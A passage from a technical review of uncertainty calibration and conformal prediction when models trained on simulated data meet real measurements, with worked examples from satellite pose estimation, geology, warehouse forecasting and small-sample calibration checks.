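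More recent papers haven't removed this difficulty. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists several ways to choose the limit, including deriving it from theory, using validation data and treating it as a design choice. The theoretical limit accounts for finite-sample error, but not for the gap between a simulator and reality. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats covariate shift separately from conditional shift, so the prediction sets don't have to allow for the worst combination of both. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, set the threshold using the model's provisional labels for unlabelled target data. In image tests, this method lost less coverage under shift but produced larger prediction sets.

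### A satellite's pose from eleven points

Chenni and colleagues tested how conformal prediction works on the SPEED+ satellite images when all the labelled data are synthetic. They trained a network on 47,966 renders to locate 11 known points on the satellite, such as corners and antenna tips. For each point $k$, the network gives a most likely pixel $q_k$ and the probability $p_k$ of that pixel. If $y_k$ is the true position, the score of an image is

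$$s = \max_k\; p_k\,\lVert y_k - q_k \rVert.$$

The score is high when the network is confident about a point but places it far from its true position. Because the score is a maximum over all 11 points, a score of at most $\tau$ means that each true point lies within its own circle of radius $\tau/p_k$. With $\tau = 2$, a point with probability 0.2 gets a radius of 10 pixels, and one with probability 0.05 gets a radius of 40.

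The prediction set contains every pose that places all 11 points inside their circles. It contains the true pose exactly when the circles contain all the true points, so the coverage guarantee for the points also applies to the pose.

The team set the threshold once on held-out renders from the benchmark's 11,994 validation images, and once on the same renders after an image-translation network had altered them to resemble the photographs. Translation changes light and texture but is meant to keep the satellite's outline in place, so the original labels should still be correct. The team trained a separate translation network for each kind of lighting, using unlabelled photographs. The pose network didn't change.

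The test images were 6,740 photographs taken in diffuse light and 2,791 taken under the direct lamp. The table shows coverage with plain renders and with renders translated by CycleGAN, one of two translation methods that gave nearly the same results.

| Target | Diffuse light, plain | Diffuse light, translated | Direct lamp, plain | Direct lamp, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 93.7% |
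| 90% | 80.4% | 93.6% | 66.0% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 92.8% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 92.1% | 1.5% | 87.9% |

With plain renders, coverage met the strictest target but fell far short of the looser ones. Under the lamp, only 10.6% of real scores were below the 80% threshold, but 96.8% were below the 95% threshold. The network did worse on most photographs than on 80% of renders, but better than on the worst 5%. Those few failures made the 95% threshold large enough to cover nearly every photograph. This coverage was luck, because a network with fewer failures on renders would have a lower threshold and could miss many more photographs.

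These results also show how loose the total variation bound can be. At the 80% target, coverage under the lamp was 69 points too low, so the total variation distance between the score distributions must be at least 0.69. At the 95% target, the bound would therefore guarantee at most 26% coverage, but actual coverage was 96.8%.

Dolgov's 90% regions covered only 9–15% of rotation errors on the same lamp photographs, compared with 66% in this study. The networks and scores are very different. Dolgov's network estimates the pose directly and uses the same angular margin for every image, whereas the circles here grow when the network is less confident. But a looser target was enough to reduce coverage to a similar level here.

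### Flagged and missed failures

A set that excludes the true pose can fail in two ways. If no pose of the rigid satellite fits all the circles, the set is empty, which warns the user not to trust the estimate. If a wrong pose happens to fit all the circles, the set looks normal and the user gets no warning, which Chenni and colleagues call a missed failure. The table shows both kinds of failure as shares of all test photographs.

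| Target and held-out images | Diffuse light, empty | Diffuse light, missed | Direct lamp, empty | Direct lamp, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, plain | 11.6% | 8.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 90%, translated | 3.5% | 2.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| 80%, plain | 27.5% | 41.3% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| 80%, translated | 5.0% | 2.2% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| 70%, plain | 46.1% | 43.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |
| 70%, translated | 6.5% | 1.3% | 9.0% | 3.1% |

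Under the lamp with plain renders, lowering the coverage target from 80% to 70% reduced missed failures even though coverage got worse. Smaller circles are harder for any pose to satisfy, so more of the failures produced empty sets. Translation reduced missed failures to at most 3.3% with either method.

Coverage was still not exact after translation. In diffuse light, it hardly changed between the 90% and 70% targets. The researchers suggest that most photographs score well below all the translated thresholds, while a few, on which the network fails badly, score above all of them. The translated images may also be harder than real photographs, because the lamp versions contain large overexposed areas that hide some points.

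Larger circles also make the pose estimate less accurate, because the method averages poses sampled from within them. In two example photographs at the 90% target, the typical radius was 86 to 111 pixels with translated renders and about 11 with plain ones. At the 70% target, the pose estimates were about as accurate with translated renders as with plain ones, and coverage was 88% to 92%. A user would need labelled photographs to know that the 70% target gives this result.

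Translation changes only the threshold here. Plain renders would give the same sets with a suitable target coverage, which is between 90% and 95% for most of the translated results. Translation is valuable because it finds a suitable threshold without real labels. The test was favourable, though, because the translation networks trained on photographs from the same collections as the test images. Chenni and colleagues say that conditions missing from those photographs could reduce coverage again, and that their results guarantee nothing for other satellites or lighting.

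Adapting the pose network with unlabelled photographs doesn't restore coverage. When Dolgov recalculated some of his network's internal averages on photographs, its errors fell. But coverage of the 90% rotation regions under the lamp rose only to 11–20%, because he still set the regions' size from errors on renders.

### Average coverage, individual cases and usefulness

Even without a shift, a 90% guarantee can leave some kinds of input with less than 90% coverage. Dolgov grouped renders by the satellite's distance. A margin fixed in metres covered 92.9% of positions for the nearest fifth and 80.9% for the farthest. A margin proportional to distance reversed the pattern, covering 73.9% for the nearest fifth and 96.4% for the farthest. On the lamp photographs, the fixed margin covered 58.4% for the nearest fifth and 0.1% for the farthest.

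Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs about methods that reach the target coverage at almost every individual input, whatever the data distribution. When inputs vary continuously, such methods must produce intervals of infinite average length, so a useful guarantee of this kind needs assumptions about the data. A more modest goal is coverage within each of a few groups, such as near and far satellites, using a separate threshold for each group. Each group then needs enough held-out cases, and those cases must be exchangeable with the new ones in that group. Thresholds fitted on renders would still be wrong for photographs.

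High coverage can also come from sets that are too large to be useful. Dolgov trained a weaker version of his network, in which only the last layers learned from the renders. Its 90% rotation regions covered 70–71% of the lamp photographs, far more than the better network's 9–15%. But each region contained 53–56% of all orientations, so random regions of the same size would have covered more than half of the photographs. To cover 90% of the lamp photographs, one version of the better network would need regions that contain about 78% of all orientations. Like the search-and-rescue sets that listed every terrain, such regions would be valid but would give a navigator almost no information.

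### Adjusting the sets as labels arrive

When true labels arrive after the predictions, the user can correct the coverage without knowing what caused the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a simple rule:

1. Start with the permitted miss rate, $\alpha_1 = \alpha$.
2. Make the prediction set for case $t$ as usual, but with miss rate $\alpha_t$.
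3. When the true label arrives, set $\text{err}_t$ to 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the rate with a small step size $\gamma$ and continue:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With a 90% target and $\gamma = 0.005$, each miss lowers the rate by 0.0045, which makes the next prediction set larger. Each success raises the rate by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss.

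The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes every answer and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

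With the values above, the right-hand side is $181/T$. This guarantees an average miss rate within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000. A larger $\gamma$ gives a faster guarantee but makes set sizes fluctuate more. In a later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès adjust the step size automatically and prove results for shorter periods.

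In tests on the volatility of 12 stocks, the original rule kept coverage over two-year windows close to 90%. A fixed miss rate clearly failed for four of the stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

Long-run average coverage is a weak guarantee, however. A method that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage without using the data. Similarly, if real errors are larger than any in the simulated held-out set, the rule can alternate between sets that are too small and sets that include everything, unless the user adds real scores to the held-out data as they arrive.

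The update requires only knowing whether the set contained the true answer, but *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that most such methods assume the true label arrives after every prediction. Dolgov rules out the approach for a spacecraft in orbit, which has no true poses to compare with its estimates. A laboratory that sends some samples for independent analysis does get some true values, even if they take a week to arrive. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) points out that late labels help only if they are still relevant to the current prediction. Last week's analyses could help correct for a slowly ageing sensor, but not for a fault that comes and goes within an hour.

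## How many labelled real measurements are enough?

Few laboratories get a true value after every prediction, but many could pay once for a few dozen independent analyses. They can use those labels either to restore a model's calibration without changing its weights or to check whether its probabilities and intervals are right. They can't use the same labels for both, because a correction nearly always looks good on the data used to fit it. A convincing check often needs more labels than a simple correction.

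### One number or a whole curve

Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.9 on real data but is right only 70% of the time. We can correct this by measuring its accuracy on $n$ labelled real cases and using the measured accuracy as the stated confidence. The measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/n}$ and differs from the true accuracy by about 0.8 standard errors on average. The new confidence is therefore off by about 0.07 with 25 labels, 0.04 with 100 and 0.02 with 400, compared with 0.20 before the correction.

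A correction with eight separate steps fits each step to about an eighth of the labels. Each step's error is therefore about $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8, times as large as if it were fitted to all of them, and matching that precision takes roughly eight times as many labels.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, compared how many labels different methods need. Their model, Laya, reads a text and picks one of several listed options. They divided 1,065 questions into four groups by question type and number of options, and averaged the ECE over the groups. Language models wrote and labelled the questions, so the comparison does not test the methods on real data.

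| Correction, fitted separately in each group | Labels per group needed to cut the average ECE by 35% |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 20 |
| Histogram (each confidence replaced by the accuracy of its bin) | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 |

Temperature scaling improved little beyond 10 labels per group. It reduced the average ECE from 0.143 to 0.089 with 10 labels per group and to 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels and reached 0.046 with 320.

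Using a single temperature for all the questions worsened the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five, so no single temperature could correct both. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how many groups of questions need a separate correction, which is hard to know before labelling anything.

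Fitting a separate curve for each class takes even more labelled samples when some classes are rare. If a mineral occurs in 2% of samples, 1,000 labelled samples contain only about 20 examples of it. Isotonic regression can then assign a class zero probability, which *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) gives as the reason the method's log loss is sometimes infinite. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) found that smooth corrections generally beat those based on bins in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images.

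### The spread of conformal coverage

A conformal threshold for a 90% target needs at least nine held-out errors, because with eight the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist. Nine are enough for 90% coverage on average over all possible sets of nine, but the threshold from any particular set may cover far more or far less.

The size of this spread is known exactly if the cases are independent and no errors tie. Replace each held-out error by the share of all real errors that are smaller than it. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the coverage of the threshold is simply the $k$-th smallest of them. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) uses this argument to show that

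$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

The mean is $\mu = k/(n+1)$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(n+2)}$. For a 90% target this gives:

| Held-out cases | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Beta(9, 1) | 0.09 | 72% to 99% |
| 49 | Beta(45, 5) | 0.04 | 82% to 96% |
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 0.03 | 85% to 94% |
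| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.01 | 88% to 92% |

With 49 cases, the number of real structures in the diffraction study, coverage has a 12% chance of being below 85%. This chance does not depend on the model or its accuracy.

Someone who needs more assurance can choose a larger threshold. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a modified rule for this purpose. With 49 cases, taking the 48th smallest error instead of the 45th gives a 96% chance that coverage is at least 90%, up from 55%. The intervals are then wider and cover 96% of new cases on average.

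*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the formula fails if the held-out cases depend on one another or come from a different distribution than the new ones. A thousand simulated cases would therefore give a very precise threshold for the simulator, but that threshold may not hold for real measurements.

### Twenty-five rocks

Geologists usually identify the minerals in a rock by counting grains under a microscope or by X-ray diffraction, both of which are slow. Measuring its chemical elements is quicker, but rocks with the same elements can contain different minerals, depending on the pressure, temperature and water content when they formed. *Simulated petrological labels enable probabilistic mineralogy prediction from whole-rock geochemistry* (Liu, Whittaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict the minerals from the elements. A thermodynamic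 simulator generated about 950,000 labelled examples by crystallising 9,946 rock compositions under randomly chosen conditions.

They tested the model on volcanic rocks from California and Nevada. They call these predictions zero-shot because the model was not trained on any measured minerals. However, part of it was trained on about 788,000 real chemical analyses that had no mineral labels, so the term is used more loosely here than elsewhere in this field.

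For most minerals, the model ranked rocks fairly well, tending to give a higher probability to rocks that contained the mineral than to rocks that didn't. The predicted amounts were biased, with quartz typically twice the measured value and iron–titanium oxides about a third of it.

The team then fitted a correction with 123 adjustable numbers, which rescales the probabilities and amounts of seven mineral categories, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows the results on 111 other rocks. Log loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and can be negative here because amounts are continuous.

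| Labelled rocks used for the fit | Log loss | Average error in amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4 | 11.0% |
| About 25 | 3.97 | – |
| 54 | – | 10.6% |
| 368 | 0.97 | 9.5% |

Fitting to about 25 rocks gave 76% of the improvement in log loss that fitting to 368 rocks gave. The remaining 24% was 3 nats, which means that the larger fit gave the measured minerals about 20 times the probability density. The errors in amounts barely changed. A model that is confidently wrong can greatly lower its log loss by spreading its probability more widely, without getting closer to the right answer.

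With so few labelled rocks, the correction partly reflects how common each mineral is. In one rhyolite, it raised the predicted probability of biotite from 0.51 to 0.98, and the rock did contain biotite. The rock had no iron–titanium oxides, but the correction raised their probability from 0.65 to 0.94, probably because 93% of the test rocks contain them.

The method needed more than 25 labels, because Liu and colleagues used the 111 rocks to choose how strongly to restrain the 123 numbers. They drew the learning curve from the same rocks, which makes it somewhat optimistic. A more reliable result comes from 161 rocks that they kept for a single test, where a fit on 25 rocks lowered log loss from 9.36 to 1.58.

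It is also unclear whether the simulator was worth using if the goal is low log loss. A small network trained directly on 26 measured rocks, using the same pretrained representation of their chemistry, had a log loss 1.38 nats lower than the corrected model. With all 368 rocks, its log loss was still 0.70 nats lower. The corrected model predicted amounts with smaller errors from 210 rocks upwards, and it can predict 21 minerals instead of seven categories. Liu and colleagues attribute the corrected model's weaker confidence to the wide range of conditions in the simulations, and randomising a simulator broadly does usually have this effect.

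### A few weeks of deliveries

Early labels can also make predictions worse. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) forecast the volume of goods arriving at a large retailer's warehouses after the retailer changed its rules for ordering stock. Nobody had real data under the new rules, so they trained the forecaster on a simulator that replayed past demand, prices and delivery times. In both deployments they studied, this forecaster had smaller errors than the same network trained on real data from the old rules.

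After four weeks of real deliveries, the researchers began correcting each new forecast with a straight line fitted to all earlier forecasts and outcomes. They call this calibration, but it adjusts the forecasts themselves and involves no probabilities. The table shows average percentage errors before and after the correction for two networks, one that forecasts the total directly and one that adds up forecasts for each product.

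| Deployment and network | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, total | 13.3 → 11.8 | 11.7 → 11.2 | 13.2 → 13.1 | 14.8 → 14.8 |
| First, by product | 13.4 → 13.5 | 13.3 → 12.4 | 13.4 → 12.3 | 13.4 → 11.2 |
| Second, total | 12.7 → 12.6 | 15.3 → 13.0 | 9.4 → 6.9 | 11.5 → 9.7 |
| Second, by product | 16.4 → 19.6 | 17.7 → 21.3 | 20.1 → 18.2 | 19.4 → 14.4 |

The correction helped in 12 of the 16 cases, but several gains were tiny, and two of the three losses were among the larger changes. Most of the errors are uncertain by 3 points or more. The best result, a drop from 9.4% to 6.9%, comes from a deployment that lasted only three months.

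The earliest corrections fit the two numbers that define a line to a month of data. That month provides only about four separate outcomes, because the forecasts made one, two and three weeks ahead all concern the same few weekly totals.

### Why ECE is too high in small samples

Chance also inflates ECE when someone uses a few labels to check a model. Take a perfectly calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidences near 0.8, spread evenly over ten bins. Each bin has ten predictions, so its accuracy misses 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, and the model gets an ECE of about 0.10 instead of zero. With $B$ equally full bins and accuracy $p$, the expected value is roughly

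$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{n}},$$

which is still 0.03 with 1,000 predictions and 0.01 with 10,000.

Fewer bins reduce this bias but let real errors cancel within a bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) cites the claim that binned estimates are too low when data are unlimited, so the estimate can be too high or too low. For Laya, the average ECE over the groups rose from 0.133 with five bins to 0.156 with twenty.

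A simulation can show how much of an ECE is due to chance. It keeps the model's confidences, randomly marks each prediction right or wrong, with the confidence as the probability of being right, and computes the ECE. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the range of ECEs expected from a perfectly calibrated model. Khan and Misri did this for a group of 25 questions with an ECE of 0.154. They found that a perfectly calibrated model would score above 0.195 one time in twenty, so their 25 labels could not show that the model was miscalibrated. For the group of 270 twelve-option questions, the same threshold was 0.036, far below the measured ECE of 0.225.

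*A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a confidence interval for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Berta and colleagues prefer to compare corrections by how much they improve a proper scoring rule, which also shows when a correction has made a model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Measurements that share a source

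All of these calculations treat labelled cases as independent. Scans of one specimen are not independent, because they share its impurities and crystal orientation, and neither are patches of one image in the search-and-rescue arena.

Suppose each specimen contributes $m$ scans, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on two scans of the same specimen. Then $n$ scans contain about as much information as

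$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Two hundred scans of ten specimens, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 19. Taking more scans of the same ten specimens would hardly help, since the figure can never exceed 20.

An honest interval comes from resampling whole sources:

1. Group the measurements by source, such as the photograph, specimen or day.
2. Draw as many sources as there are in the data, with replacement, and keep every measurement from each one drawn.
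3. Recompute the accuracy, coverage or log loss.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Liu and colleagues resampled 135 geological units this way, because rocks from one unit have similar chemistry. Resampling does not remove the upward bias of ECE, and it is unreliable with only a handful of sources.

The same grouping should determine which labels are used to fit the correction and which are used to check it. When Khan and Misri split their questions at random, separate temperatures lowered the average ECE from 0.143 to 0.073. When they fitted on six of their seven question sets and tested on the seventh, the average ECE fell only to 0.099. The correction helped 31 of 33 versions of the model with random splits, but only 21 when a whole set was held out.

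### Detecting a fall in coverage

Suppose a team has set 90% intervals on thousands of simulated cases and wants to know whether coverage on real measurements has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants at least an 80% chance of noticing the fall. For a target $p_0$ and a feared value $p_1$, the usual approximation is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.494 + 0.337}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 69.$$

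The approximation slightly underestimates how many measurements are needed, because the number of misses has to be a whole number. An exact calculation shows that 78 are enough. The team raises an alarm if 13 or more of the 78 true values fall outside their intervals. This happens 4.5% of the time when coverage is 90%, and 81% of the time when it is 80%.

Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 250 measurements, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Dependence between measurements can increase the number even more. With 20 scans per specimen and a correlation of 0.5 between scans of the same specimen, it takes about 820 scans of 41 specimens to match 78 independent measurements.

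If the intervals themselves came from a small real set, chance affects both the threshold and the test, as *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) stresses. With a threshold from 49 cases, the team would raise an alarm 13% of the time even if nothing had changed. Some of those alarms would be useful, because the intervals from that particular threshold really would cover less than 90% of true values.

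### Combining many simulations with a few real trials

*Prediction-powered inference* reduces the number of real trials by using simulated ones as rough guesses of the outcome. It needs some cases that someone has run both in reality and in simulation. If $Y_i$ is the real result of case $i$, $f_i$ its simulated result, and there are $n$ such pairs and $N$ further simulations, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

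The second term measures the simulator's average error. Subtracting it from the first term gives the right answer on average, even if the simulator is badly biased. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the method to robots, which requires a simulated copy of each real scene.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 60 of 100 real tasks, while its simulated copy succeeds in 70 of the same tasks and in 72% of 5,000 others. The simulation overestimates success by 10 percentage points on the shared tasks, so the estimated real success rate is 72% − 10% = 62%. If the real and simulated outcomes differed in 12 of the 100 tasks, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.9 from the real tasks alone. Adding the simulations reduces the standard error as much as another 110 real attempts would.

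That gain depends on how often the simulated and real outcomes match on the same task. If the robot had instead succeeded in 75 of the 100 tasks in simulation, and the simulated and real outcomes had differed in 25, the standard error would be 4.8 points, and thousands of simulations would have added almost no precision. The real tasks must also be chosen at random, as in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which draws them from the full list of scenes. If the team picked the easier scenes for the real robot, the correction would be wrong for the others.

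The method works for any metric that is an average over cases, including coverage, the Brier score and log loss. Expected calibration error (ECE) isn't such an average, because it takes absolute values after grouping the cases.

### Is a synthetic dataset worth using?

A team with some real training data may want to know whether adding a synthetic dataset would improve its model. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, designed a test that tries to answer this with few real test cases. It compares a model trained on real data with one trained on real and synthetic data together:

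1. Run both models on a batch of real test cases and record the difference in loss for each case.
2. Flip the signs of these differences at random and compare the new average with the original one. If the synthetic data make no difference, positive and negative signs should be equally likely, so the original average shouldn't stand out.
3. Treat each flip as a bet at fair odds that the original average is higher, starting with a stake of 1.
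4. If the stake falls to half, or stops growing, carry what is left to a fresh batch.
5. Declare the synthetic data useful once the stake reaches 10.

A gambler in a fair game has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten. Unlike an ordinary test, a test based on this limit stays valid if the team checks the results after every batch and stops whenever it likes.

For scheduling data packets in a wireless network, the test detected 66% of the useful synthetic datasets after 16 test episodes and 78% after an average of 88. For predicting maps of radio signal strength, it detected 46% after 50 maps and only 51% after an average of 227. With a different measure of error on the same maps, it detected 93% after 40. False alarms stayed below 10% throughout. An ordinary t-test with a sample size fixed in advance did about as well, so the main benefit is being able to keep testing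 without a fixed sample size.

The guarantee assumes that synthetic data can't make a model worse, which is one of the things a user would want to find out. The "real" data in these experiments also came from simulators, either a network model or more detailed ray tracing. The test covers synthetic data used to supplement real data, not to replace it. In principle, though, a team could use the same procedure to compare two models trained on different simulators, with log loss as the measure.

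### What to report

Anyone who publishes zero-shot results should test on real data that had no other role, whether in fitting a correction, choosing settings or deciding when to stop training. Every figure needs an interval from resampling whole sources, along with the number of sources. The report should state:

- accuracy, next to the score for always naming the most common class;
- calibration, as average confidence minus accuracy, a proper score such as log loss, and ECE with its binning rule and the value that chance alone would produce;
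- the share of inputs that the model answered, without which a segmenter that labels 1% of the pixels can look almost perfect;
- coverage and the average size of the sets or intervals, with the target and the number and origin of the cases behind the threshold.
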